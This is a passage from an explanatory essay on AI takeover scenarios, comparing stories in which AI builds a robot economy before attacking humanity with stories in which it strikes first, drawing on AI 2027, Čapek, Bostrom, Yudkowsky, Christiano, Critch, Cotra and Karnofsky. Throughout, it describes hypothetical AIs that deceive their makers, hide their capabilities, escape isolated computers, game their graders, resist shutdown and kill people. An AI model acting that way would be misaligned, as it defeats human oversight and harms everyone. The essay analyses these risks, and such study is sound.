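# AI takeover scenarios in which a robot industry is built before humanity is attacked

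## What these stories are and why the order of events matters

An AI takeover is an event, or a slow process, in which one or more AIs gain control that humans can no longer reverse. Novelists have written about the idea for a century, and forecasters and AI researchers have since attached dates, factory outputs and growth rates to it. The best known of the forecasters' and researchers' accounts is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025). In its "race" ending, an AI that is deceiving its makers helps the United States build robots quickly, then kills everyone with a biological weapon once it has enough robots.

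In these stories, robot factories are built before the AI starts killing people. Other writers have the AI attack while people still run the power stations. The order matters because it determines what the AI needs from people, how long it needs it, and what people could do in the meantime.

### Forecasts in the form of stories

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a detailed story with dates for its events. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer it as their best guess about the future, but they call it one of many possible futures and liken the exercise to the American military's games about a war over Taiwan. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

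A story can be its writers' best guess and still be unlikely. Suppose it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the steps before it. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even if no other story of equal detail is more likely. The date in *AI 2027* is also a best guess. Its writers chose 2027 because it was their modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human mental work). Their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, advises readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) to treat it as an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that events would go more slowly about four times in five. A delay of several years would count against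 the timetable but not against the order of events.

Writing a scenario at this level of detail also means dealing with logistics, such as who runs the power stations once humans are gone. Someone who only estimates the probability of human extinction doesn't have to explain this.

### Why an AI might want people out of the way

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, which need not involve malice or a malfunction. Engineers train a large neural network by reinforcing behaviour that earns high marks, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and they judge the result mostly by watching what it does. In *AI 2027*, most of this training rewards success at difficult tasks and a small part rewards honesty. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the graders cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so the AI learns to look honest.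 Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a chief executive who wants profit and treats regulation as an annoyance. They also point to a real case in which OpenAI researchers caught models hacking the grading system during training to get higher scores. That case supports the claim that an AI can earn high marks without doing what its makers intended, but a further argument is needed to show that it would want to be rid of people.

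Almost any large project goes better with more knowledge, more resources and fewer interruptions. The AI in the story, called Agent-4, ends up with roughly those goals: to go on doing AI research, to gain influence and to avoid shutdown. People are an obstacle because they can switch the AI off, retrain it or build a rival, and because they use land and electricity that it could use for other purposes. In the story, Agent-4 has about as much concern for human wishes as most humans have for those of insects. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports the same view in milder terms. On his account, a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, would not hate humans but could pursue its goals better without them.

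The authors acknowledge that this is the least settled part of the story. They are quite uncertain about what goals early systems would have, and they find no consensus in the literature.

### The dependence problem

An AI that killed everyone today would also disable itself, because it needs chips and electricity, and people make the chips, supply the power and repair the equipment. Without people, power stations would run out of fuel or shut down with nobody to restart them, and data centres would go dark once their backup generators had used up their fuel. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, made this point in January 2026, saying that AIs that killed every last person too early would be "taking themselves down with us".

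Keeping a chip running depends on many people, as the failure of a single piece of equipment shows. Transformers raise and lower the voltage of electricity on its way from the power station to the user. At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, one of the three large transformers at the North Hyde substation in west London disconnected from the grid. It had caught fire, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. The transformer next to it disconnected soon afterwards, leaving the substation unable to supply anyone. The outage hit Heathrow Airport, a hospital, road and rail services and thousands of homes, and NESO lists three data centres among the sites that lost power. Data centres generally get through such interruptions on batteries and diesel generators, but the generators need people to deliver fuel.

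Replacing a burnt-out transformer starts with firefighters, and with engineers who make the site safe. Someone then orders a new unit. Miners dig the iron ore and copper, a steelworks rolls a special steel for the core, and factory workers wind the coils, much of it by hand, before they dry, fill and test the machine. It can weigh well over a hundred tonnes, so a haulier needs a special trailer and a route with strong enough bridges, as well as a ship if the factory is abroad. At the site, a crew sets it on its foundations, connects it and tests it again. American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025, and 144 weeks for the type that links a power station to the grid, according to survey figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reported by Power Magazine. By May 2026 the wait was up to four years, according to ESS News' *US transformer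 market faces severe supply constraints* (2026), and Hitachi Energy did not expect to open its new American plant until 2028.

These waits are partly due to demand from other customers, which would end if humanity were gone. An AI alone on Earth would have many idle transformers to choose from, but nobody to unbolt one, move it and wire it in. Leaving the grid would not help much. Some developers of large data centres now plan to generate their own power on site to avoid the wait for a connection, according to ESS News, but a private power station also relies on fuel suppliers and repair crews.

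Chips are harder to produce than transformers. In a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026)). He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the work depends on what particular people know about particular machines. He says AI also depends on miners, loggers and the technicians who climb poles and enter crawl spaces to connect fibre-optic cable. These people have to be where the work is, such as at a mine in Chile if a resource comes from there. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable to do so, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Her reply concerns the AI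 of some years from now, and today's AI still depends on these workers.

Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it has enough physical infrastructure to maintain and expand itself without any living humans. To maintain itself, it would need robots to repair power lines and buildings. It could begin expanding by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but those gains would run out. It would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the data centres and power stations to run them. In the scenarios, AI usually becomes self-sufficient through a robot economy, meaning AI-run mines, power plants, factories and robots that produce more of themselves. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to exist within ten years.

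AI would need robots as well as intelligence to meet her definition, so the milestone depends partly on what work people choose to hand over. If AI became able to run every power station but people kept doing the job themselves, it would have the skill but no robots to do the work.

### Building first and striking first

In the build-first order, the robot economy exists before the AI attacks. The sequence has four stages:

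1. Dependence. People run the physical systems that keep the AI going, and they can still shut it down. Open hostility would cost it everything.
2. Cooperative build-up. The AI does useful work and appears trustworthy, and people and AI together automate industry. This is the build-up period. In *AI 2027* the robot factories stand in special economic zones, areas where the government waives ordinary regulation.
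3. Self-sufficiency. Robots can now run, repair and enlarge the whole system. People may go on working in it, but it no longer needs them.
4. Attack. The AI removes the people, and its industry carries on.

The length of the second stage depends heavily on the doubling time, which is how long an economy or a stock of robots takes to double. Growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over thirteen doublings. At one doubling a year, that is more than thirteen years, long enough for several elections and for people to change their minds. At one doubling every two months, it is a little over two years.

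In the strike-first order, the AI either attacks while it still needs human labour or relies on a technology that replaces industry quickly. The usual candidate is molecular nanotechnology, which would consist of microscopic machines that copy themselves. A post on an internet forum, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, gives the case for it from the AI's point of view. Such machines might take weeks to develop, would take people by surprise, and would free the AI from needing the electricity grid or the people who run it. Conventional robot factories are large and visible, and people could bomb them before they were finished. But many readers doubt that such nanotechnology is possible, and more doubt that an AI could invent it quickly. The post therefore also describes a plan for an AI without nanotechnology, which has to build its factories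 before it attacks. The AI takes control of one country through human figureheads, spends about a year on robots that build more robots, and only then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones.

If the AI attacks before building a robot industry, the reader must accept either an extraordinary invention or an AI that can get by for a time on salvage and captive labour. If it builds first, the robots and factories can be of a recognisable kind, but the reader must accept that the AI can hide its intentions, or keep people from acting on their suspicions, for as long as construction takes.

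### Winning, surviving and wanting to attack

Writers on AI takeover often fail to distinguish three questions: whether an AI could win a conflict with humanity, whether it could survive afterward, and whether it would want to attack at all.

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources, and they would have the advantage if they acted together. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more doubtful in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), but he considers the harder task of killing every human being. His team concluded that using all the world's nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still spare more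 than 800,000, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would then have to hunt down the communities that had isolated themselves.

To complete that last task, an AI would have to keep itself running. Vermeer lists four things it would need: the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems that make the weapons, the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without them. He includes the last because the killing would have to continue after society had begun to collapse, and an AI that lost power in the first weeks could not finish it. The same robots could both finish the attack and maintain the power supply, which may be why authors so often have the completion of the robot economy make both possible.

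Takeover and extinction are still separate events, since an AI could take over and leave people alive. Cotra considers it plausible that AI could firmly control the world while humans still did key physical tasks. She suggests that thousands of people might be enough, wearing head cameras and following instructions through earpieces, alongside millions of robots. Lee guesses that it would take tens of millions of people, and doubts that they would put up with it. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, argues that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so the AI could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. An AI would therefore need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but not to take over, which might happen years earlier.

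Whether an AI would want to attack is a separate question, which Vermeer's team deliberately left out. An AI that depends on people has a reason to hold off only if it needs to survive the attack. One that cared about a single result, and not about its own survival, could attack on the first day even if it would be destroyed along with its victims. In *AI 2027*, the individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being switched off, but the collective they form tries to preserve itself and expand, so it has a reason to wait. Becoming self-sufficient removes one reason for an AI to spare people, but any reason to kill them has to come from its goals, which are what the authors are least sure about.

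Two questions remain about the build-first stories. The first is why they put the industry before the attack, and whether the reasons hold up when a long build-up also gives people time to notice and respond. The second is whether people would help to build the industry. The stories depend on consent to automation, here meaning that people buy, build or permit it, or at least do not obstruct it, even if they dislike it. In Alexander's summary of *AI 2027*, the United States and China pursue full automation over public objections. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it will be faster and cheaper, and she doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

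## 1920 to 2022: how earlier takeover stories dealt with the need for human labour

In 1920 the Czech writer Karel Čapek wrote a play about machines that take over the world's work and then kill the people who made them. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to shape the debate about AI, left out the long period of factory building. They assumed an AI would invent a much faster way of making things, and so would need human labour only briefly.

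### Čapek's robots

*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923) is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers from a living paste, with vats for livers and brains and a spinning mill for nerves. The English word "robot" comes from the play.

Customers buy the robots because they are cheap. A robot costs $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and does the work of two and a half men for three-quarters of a cent an hour. Busman, the firm's business manager, expects any factory that doesn't buy robots to go out of business. Half a million robots already grow corn in Argentina, and prices have fallen to a third of what they were. Domin, the general manager, promises that in ten years goods will cost practically nothing and nobody will have to work.

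By the second act, ten years later, workers in America have revolted and smashed robots, other people have given the robots guns to put the revolt down, and governments have since used them as soldiers. Nobody is having children any more. Universities petition for fewer robots, but the shareholders refuse, governments want bigger armies and manufacturers keep ordering. Helena, Domin's wife, asks whether anyone has called for production to stop altogether. Gall, the company's chief physiologist, answers that no one has the courage. He says people would stone anyone who tried, because it is more convenient to let the robots do the work. Even after news arrives of a robot revolt, which the managers believe has failed, Domin plans to build a factory in every country, each making robots that will hate the robots from the others.

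Some people profit, others object, and the factory keeps running. Replying to critics in 1923, Čapek wrote that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

The managers in *R.U.R.* are wrong about the revolt. The robots have seized firearms, railways, ships and radio stations, and their organisation orders them to kill every human, spare the factories, mines and machinery, and then go back to work. The robot industry exists before the attack, but people built it for their own reasons, not as part of a robot plan. The robots became hostile later, after Gall had secretly altered a few hundred of them to make them more like humans. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI is already deceiving its makers while it helps them build.

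Čapek's robots also run into the dependence problem, but they depend on humans for knowledge. The method for making robots exists only in a manuscript by its inventor, old Rossum, and the managers count on it to protect them. Domin expects the robots to submit as soon as they find out that they cannot make more of themselves, but they attack before they find out. Needing human help deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about the need. The managers then agree to trade the manuscript for their lives, but learn that Helena burned it that morning in the hope of closing the factory. Gall cannot reconstruct it from memory, and says he would need experiments that might take years.

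A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have nine million spindles running day and night, with no room left for what they produce. Eight million robots have died that year, and the machines meant to make new ones turn out only shapeless lumps. Within twenty years no robots will be left. Alquist, the one man they spared, is a builder who doesn't know the formula. The play ends with two robots falling in love, which hints that life may start again, though Seton Hill University notes that the English translator toned the ending down considerably.

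By Cotra's definition these robots are not self-sufficient, because they can run the mines and the mills but cannot replace themselves as they wear out. They are worse off than the survivors in Lee's thought experiment about the chip industry, who still have the textbooks as well as the machines. A more careful attacker would have checked that it had the recipe before killing everyone who might know it, and later writers on AI generally assume a very careful attacker.

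### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes such an attacker in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposes that an AI wants to seize power over the world, and leaves its motives to the next chapter. He credits it with some or all of six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, planning, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. This is a strong assumption, because an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, as *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains.

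The story starts with what Bostrom calls the pre-criticality phase, in which human researchers build a "seed AI" that can improve its own intelligence. At first the researchers do most of the work, and the AI takes over more of it as it becomes more capable. The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement then makes it better at finding the next one, and its abilities rise very quickly. By the end of this phase it no longer needs programmers, but it still runs on computers and electricity that other people supply.

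The next stage is covert preparation. The AI works out a long-term plan, and it may hide how capable it has become and pretend to be cooperative and docile. If its makers have kept it on an isolated computer, it can hack its way out or persuade someone to connect it to the internet. It can then spread to more machines and earn money, legally or illegally.

Bostrom gives the AI several ways to act on the physical world at this stage. It could hack robotic arms and automated laboratories, persuade people to serve as its "legs and hands", or pay for services. He thinks one pliable accomplice would probably be enough. One person could not run a copper mine, but the AI needs help only with something very small, a first device it can use to start building its own machinery.

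The last phase, overt implementation, begins when the AI is strong enough to stop hiding. It might open with a sudden strike that kills humanity, using a weapon the AI has secretly invented and put in place. If the weapon copies itself, the initial stock could be microscopic. Or the AI might be so sure of its position that it builds over the land people live on without attacking them first. Bostrom imagines molecular factories covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, nuclear reactors and computing facilities, perhaps within days or weeks.

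In Bostrom's scenario, most of the industry therefore appears in the final phase, during or after the killing. His AI and the one in *AI 2027* both pretend to cooperate. In *AI 2027* officials can see the robot factories and are pleased with them, so the AI has to conceal only its intentions. Bostrom's AI also has to conceal its project, which is easier because the project would fit in a laboratory.

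He also mentions methods that use no new weapons technology, such as manipulating politics and financial markets or hacking existing weapons. He thinks these may be needlessly slow compared with an AI building its own infrastructure at molecular speed. They might well bring an AI to power, but it would still rely on human power stations and chip factories, and he doesn't explain in that passage how it would replace them.

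Bostrom offers the details only as illustrations and warns readers not to fixate on them. He also stipulates that the AI will not adopt a plan so stupid that present-day humans can see how it would fail. That is a fair assumption about a mind far better than ours, but it makes the scenario hard to criticise, because a defender can answer any flaw in a plan by saying the AI would have picked another. A more useful question is whether any plan this fast could work, which depends largely on the manufacturing technology.

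### Yudkowsky's way around human industry

Bostrom takes his worked example of a fast route from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky reasons that a fast-thinking AI would want "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the outside world quickly and on a large scale. Ordinary industry would be too slow because it moves at the speed of people and lorries.

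His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, whose machines would build things by putting molecules in exact positions. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), whose first chapter opens with a quotation describing protein engineering as the first major step towards a general ability to build this way. Proteins are a natural starting point because many of them already work as tiny machines. A cell makes a protein by stringing small units together in the order its DNA specifies, and the string folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. If an AI could work out which string would do a given job, existing biology could make the parts.

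In Yudkowsky's example, the AI orders such molecules from commercial laboratories and gets someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. They form a crude molecular machine that can take instructions. The AI uses it to build a better machine, then uses that one to build a better one still. He imagines this taking about a week once the AI can design the proteins. The story still involves human labour, from laboratory staff and couriers doing their usual jobs, but none of them has to buy a robot, approve a factory or agree to automate anything.

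The example returns in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, published on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently intelligent system with even a moderately good connection to the world could easily gain overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure". The microscopic machines in his example run on sunlight and make copies of themselves from common elements in the air, so they don't need mines or a power grid.

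Copying makes such a small start possible. A bacterium weighs roughly a trillionth of a gram, so a tonne of bacteria is about 10¹⁸ times as heavy as one. A single machine of that weight would become a tonne of machines after about 60 doublings, since 2⁶⁰ is a little over 10¹⁸. At one doubling an hour this takes two and a half days, and at one a day it takes two months. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes in a rich broth, but they soon run out of broth, and organisms that live on sunlight and air generally grow more slowly.

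An AI that killed everyone with microscopic machines would have nobody left to replace a burnt-out transformer at its data centre. To survive, it would need its molecular machines to make chips and generate electricity, or at least to make robots that could maintain the existing equipment. Bostrom includes computers among the things this technology might produce. So the plan needs general-purpose manufacturing, which is much harder than making something that only copies itself and spreads.

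### The dispute over physics and experiments

Some people who take AI risk seriously find the nanotechnology hard to accept. *For FAI*, a LessWrong post, complains of "seeing all the physics swept under the rug" when people talk casually about an AI solving protein folding, or about making diamond as easily as coal. This objection is to the lack of an argument and doesn't show that the technology is impossible.

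The chemist Richard Smalley made a more specific objection in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003. He doubted that mechanical arms could place atoms one by one, because the arms would be too bulky and the atoms would stick to them. He accepted that living cells build complicated molecules with great precision, but pointed out that their machinery works in water, where many useful materials cannot be made. Drexler answered that he had never proposed arms that grip single atoms, and that his machines would bring reactive molecules together in controlled positions. Smalley's point about water applies to Yudkowsky's route, which starts with proteins in liquid and ends with hard, diamond-like machinery. The AI has to get from one kind of chemistry to the other, and nobody has yet built a general-purpose machine that does this.

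Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without an impossibly large computer. Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that one hears this objection less since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He has a point, because AlphaFold 2 is far short of superintelligence and did what the critics had thought out of reach. But it predicts the shape of a protein that someone has already specified, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would have to invent proteins that work together as a programmable machine. AlphaFold 2 also learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades. No comparable collection exists for molecular factories, since there are none to study.

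This raises the question of how much the AI would have to experiment, because engineers usually find problems they hadn't predicted when they test something new. Bostrom allows for this when he says that an AI good only at engineering might also need much broader skills to cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

Yudkowsky answers that a much more intelligent system could learn from much less evidence than people need. In *AGI Ruin* he mentions that one bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can in theory rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty such answers could therefore pick one design out of about a million (2²⁰) equally likely ones. By this reasoning, very few experiments might be enough.

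The limit describes an ideal case. The right design has to be among the million, and the AI has to know what results each design would produce, so that every test can rule out half of them. Many real tests are less informative. If a mixture of forty new proteins does nothing, the AI learns that something is wrong but not which protein is at fault. Fast thinking also doesn't speed up a laboratory. Bostrom mentions firms that boast of supplying custom-made molecules in 72 hours. If each test depended on the result of the one before, twenty rounds at that pace would take sixty days, and only two would fit into Yudkowsky's week. An AI could shorten this by ordering many variants at once or by getting its own laboratory, but it would need more money and more helpers, and would be easier to notice.

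Yudkowsky doesn't expect the AI to learn to build nanotechnology by trial and error, because a million failed attempts would use too many resources. He says an AI able to build it must have carried its skill over from quite different problems that took few resources to practise on. He makes this point in an argument about safety, since such an AI would also be working far outside the conditions in which its makers had checked its behaviour. But it also means that the AI in his scenario has to get a new physical technology right within a few attempts, having never practised on it.

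### The lower-bound reply

His broader reply is that nanotechnology is only a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and that it might well find something better. He uses nanotechnology as his example because, in his view, the least that nanomachines could achieve has already been analysed in detail and is enough to make his case. In the 2008 chapter he describes several possible variations and admits that he doesn't know which would work, adding "I'm not that smart." He argues that if one path is blocked, the AI will look for another. Bostrom similarly says that any concrete scenario can at best show a minimum for how quickly and efficiently a superintelligence could reach its goal.

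This is a good answer to the objection that an AI would not follow this particular plan. It is a weaker answer to doubts that any technology this fast is possible, because an example sets a lower bound only if it would work. If molecular factories turned out to be impossible, or to need thirty years of experiments, Yudkowsky would have to rely on the general expectation that a much more intelligent being will find some fast route.

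That expectation has some basis, since a beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. But the beginner knows the rules, including that the grandmaster may not move twice in a row. In manufacturing, people disagree about the equivalent of the rules, which is how quickly any process could turn rock, air and sunlight into working chips and power stations. Greater intelligence would help an AI find the fastest process that physics allows, but we can't infer from that how fast the process would be. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour, but this doesn't establish that a chip factory could be built in a week.

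### Faster manufacturing and shorter build-ups

The length of the build-up in any of these stories is roughly R + n × d, where R is the time needed to design and make the first working copy of the technology, n is the number of doublings, and d is the doubling time. For the growth from 10,000 robots to 100 million, n is about thirteen. If each robot weighs 70 kilograms, the 100 million weigh seven million tonnes. A molecular machine the size of a bacterium would need about 83 doublings to reach the same mass, but at one doubling an hour that would take only three and a half days, if it didn't run short of energy or materials.

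When doublings take an hour, nearly all of the delay comes from R, the research time, so the dispute over experiments matters a great deal to Yudkowsky's story. If the research takes a week, people have almost no chance to react. If it takes ten years and a large laboratory, the AI has to keep its makers' trust for all that time, even though manufacturing is quick once it starts. With ordinary robots, it is clearer how to make the first working copy, and most of the time is spent building mines, factories and power stations.

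The technology in each story determines how much human cooperation the AI needs. Yudkowsky's AI has to fool a handful of people for a short time. Cotra, who mostly writes about robots, allows that microscopic machines could replace them. Without such machines, an AI needs customers, investors, builders and officials to keep cooperating for years, as the shareholders and governments do in Čapek's play.

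## 2019 to 2024: stories in which AI first runs the economy

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needs about a week, a few laboratories and one helper who asks no questions. From 2019 onwards, several researchers who shared his worry about takeover described a slower course, in which AI improves over years and companies use each version as soon as it is profitable. By the time anything goes badly wrong, people have already put AI in charge of much of the economy, so it doesn't need a secret way around human industry.

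### Economies that people can no longer follow

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described such a future in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks the familiar picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, is probably wrong. He argues that trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. It is easier to count reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to measure wealth on paper than real control over resources. Machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, so he expects it to become very good at improving the figures, sometimes by bad means. For example, an automated police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them.

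In this account, companies, investors and governments build the machines because each of them gains, and people do get richer for a while. A country that stopped would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People lose control gradually, and he describes no killing in this half of the account.

The second half adds AIs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an AI that wanted influence would have good reason to score well, since people give more responsibility to systems that perform. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless. Once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, they would have more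 to gain from a collapse than from good behaviour. He expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. One such shock could change the incentives of thousands of separate systems in the same week, so the AIs would not need a shared plan.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes more physical industry. AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and helps design the robots for new factories. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and are afraid of missing out. The American defence establishment wants the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China, because falling even a few years behind might make the country irrelevant. Before long the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, many of them in places where few people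 used to live.

People soon lose track of what the factories are doing. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says this is partly because each AI has seen far more data about its own field than any person has, and partly because the AIs think quickly and there are very many of them. Today someone usually has to understand a job well before applying AI to it, but AI could take over the work of understanding and applying too.

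Many people in the 2021 story are frightened. For a time they could still shut down the new factories while experts worked out what was going on, but a country that did this alone would give up its military position. They also have beautiful new homes and great products. So they carry on, and judge the AIs by results. Trainers penalise an AI financial adviser for buying into a fraud once the fraud comes to light. If an AI might tamper with one camera, people make sure a hundred others are watching. This works until machines also build and maintain the cameras, and people no longer understand them.

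In the end the machines disable the sensors and seize the data centres to keep the reports perfect for ever, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Humans are "either dead or totally disempowered". The AIs want a world without reports of trouble, because that is what their training rewarded, and have no desire to conquer anyone. Christiano also mentions a variant in which an AI has an unrelated goal and behaves well in training to gain power later, much like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Such an AI would only have to stop people from taking back what it controlled, and he expects this kind of failure to come earlier in most cases.

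In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society copes better and the outcome is worse than he expected. He suspects that real societies would run into serious trouble much sooner, with AIs openly stealing from people. That would be unpleasant, but it would give society a warning that the people in his story never get.

### The robot armies Christiano left out

Readers of the 2019 post *What failure looks like* could easily conclude that humans would never have to fight robots. In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews read its first half as describing human irrelevance, not quite extinction. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the post's comments that the wording was misleading. He argued that if AIs with bad goals end up running the world, they also control its armies, and humans cannot fight back even if they unite.

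Christiano agreed that a phrase like "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement, and that a robot takeover would follow soon after people lost control, perhaps within about a year. He had left the takeover out to focus readers on the last period in which anyone could still have done something, which is over by the time robots are killing people. His slow decline and the more familiar robot war therefore belong to the same scenario, with the decline coming first.

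### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a story in which nobody attacks anyone. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), competing software firms sell AI assistants that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use them fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Within a few years this "production web" can run without outside suppliers, and most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

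People get plenty of cheap goods, which makes it hard to object to the companies. The test in American-style competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and they aren't. Countries with loose rules attract the new companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their own rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but that would mean something like a civil war against them and everyone who depends on them. The companies keep producing and eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

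Critch attributes this to competition, which he compares to a group walking to a restaurant. No matter who is in front, the others keep going if someone wanders off, and the straggler catches up. Similarly, it makes little difference whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or whether a particular company refuses to automate, because another will automate instead.

Competition explains why firms automate better than it explains why everyone dies. A firm whose AI serves its shareholders can automate as fully as one whose AI pursues only output, but those shareholders also need water and oxygen. For everyone to die, the AIs must have goals their owners never intended, or governments must fail to protect things that no single firm has a reason to protect. Critch assumes some of both. In his story, the companies' real objectives are networks of numbers that nobody can read, produced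 by training that rewarded productive business.

He also tells a fast version, with a timeline in days and months, in which software organisations without staff make deals by email. Within six months they are hiring mining, construction and robotics companies. One of them then builds free houses. At first, ten carpenters helped by robots can finish a house in six hours. Robots later replace the carpenters, and output reaches 100,000 houses a day. Existing homeowners get free cars and yachts to deter them from demanding regulation. The AIs here deliberately win people's agreement to automation with gifts, whereas in the other accounts people agree because they want what automation offers or fear falling behind.

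In the second year of the fast version, factories spread, each taking about six hours to assemble and leading to five more each day. If their number grows fivefold every day, one factory becomes nearly ten million in ten days. The number doubles about every ten hours, which is closer to the growth rate of microbes than to that of anything in heavy industry, and Critch doesn't explain how machines of that size could work so fast. His slow version doesn't depend on such speed and is easier to believe.

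### AIs that behave while they wait

Karnofsky, writing in Cold Takes in 2022, sets aside why AIs would want to overthrow humanity and assumes that they do. Using numbers from a report by Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year. The company that made the AI would have a workforce more than a thousand times the size of Google's, and it could use the earnings to buy more computers.

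As in Christiano's stories, people do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. They put AIs into management, cars, robots and military drones. The AIs mostly behave, much as people who hate their government may avoid a doomed uprising and wait for a better chance. Despite scattered incidents, the world keeps using AI.

People could still attack or switch off the places where most of the servers are, so Karnofsky's AIs need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies who had been bribed, threatened or deceived could buy it and would own it on paper. The AIs would expand it with money they earned, and could get unsuspecting manufacturers to build robots with hidden ways for the AIs to take control. After a while governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Once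 the headquarters was strong enough, AIs elsewhere would join in, and humans would all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, though Karnofsky doesn't say which.

Karnofsky doesn't think slow automation would be safe either. If people built human-level AI but ran very few copies, an escaped AI would have a great deal of computing power to use. He borrows Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few helpers and earn money to rent more servers. On this view, people could refuse to build the robots and still face a takeover, but the AI would have to arrange for its own factories later.

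Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, describes how training might lead an AI to want power. Factories play little part in it. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world profoundly by speeding up research, and she thought it could plausibly arrive in 15 to 30 years. She imagines a company training one large neural network on many different tasks, from programming to writing novels, with people grading the results. As in *AI 2027*, the AI learns to please the graders rather than to be honest. The company releases it because it has passed its tests and rivals are close behind. Copies of it then do research faster than people can follow. Once people can no longer stop them, the AIs can get what they want more reliably by taking over, possibly by force.

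### Human hands as the first robots

None of these accounts explains in much detail how AI running on servers would come to produce large numbers of machines. Shulman took up that question in June 2023, in a long interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He supposes that AI has already automated AI research and is doing the work of hundreds of millions of researchers, but that there are still few robots because the industry makes only hundreds of thousands a year.

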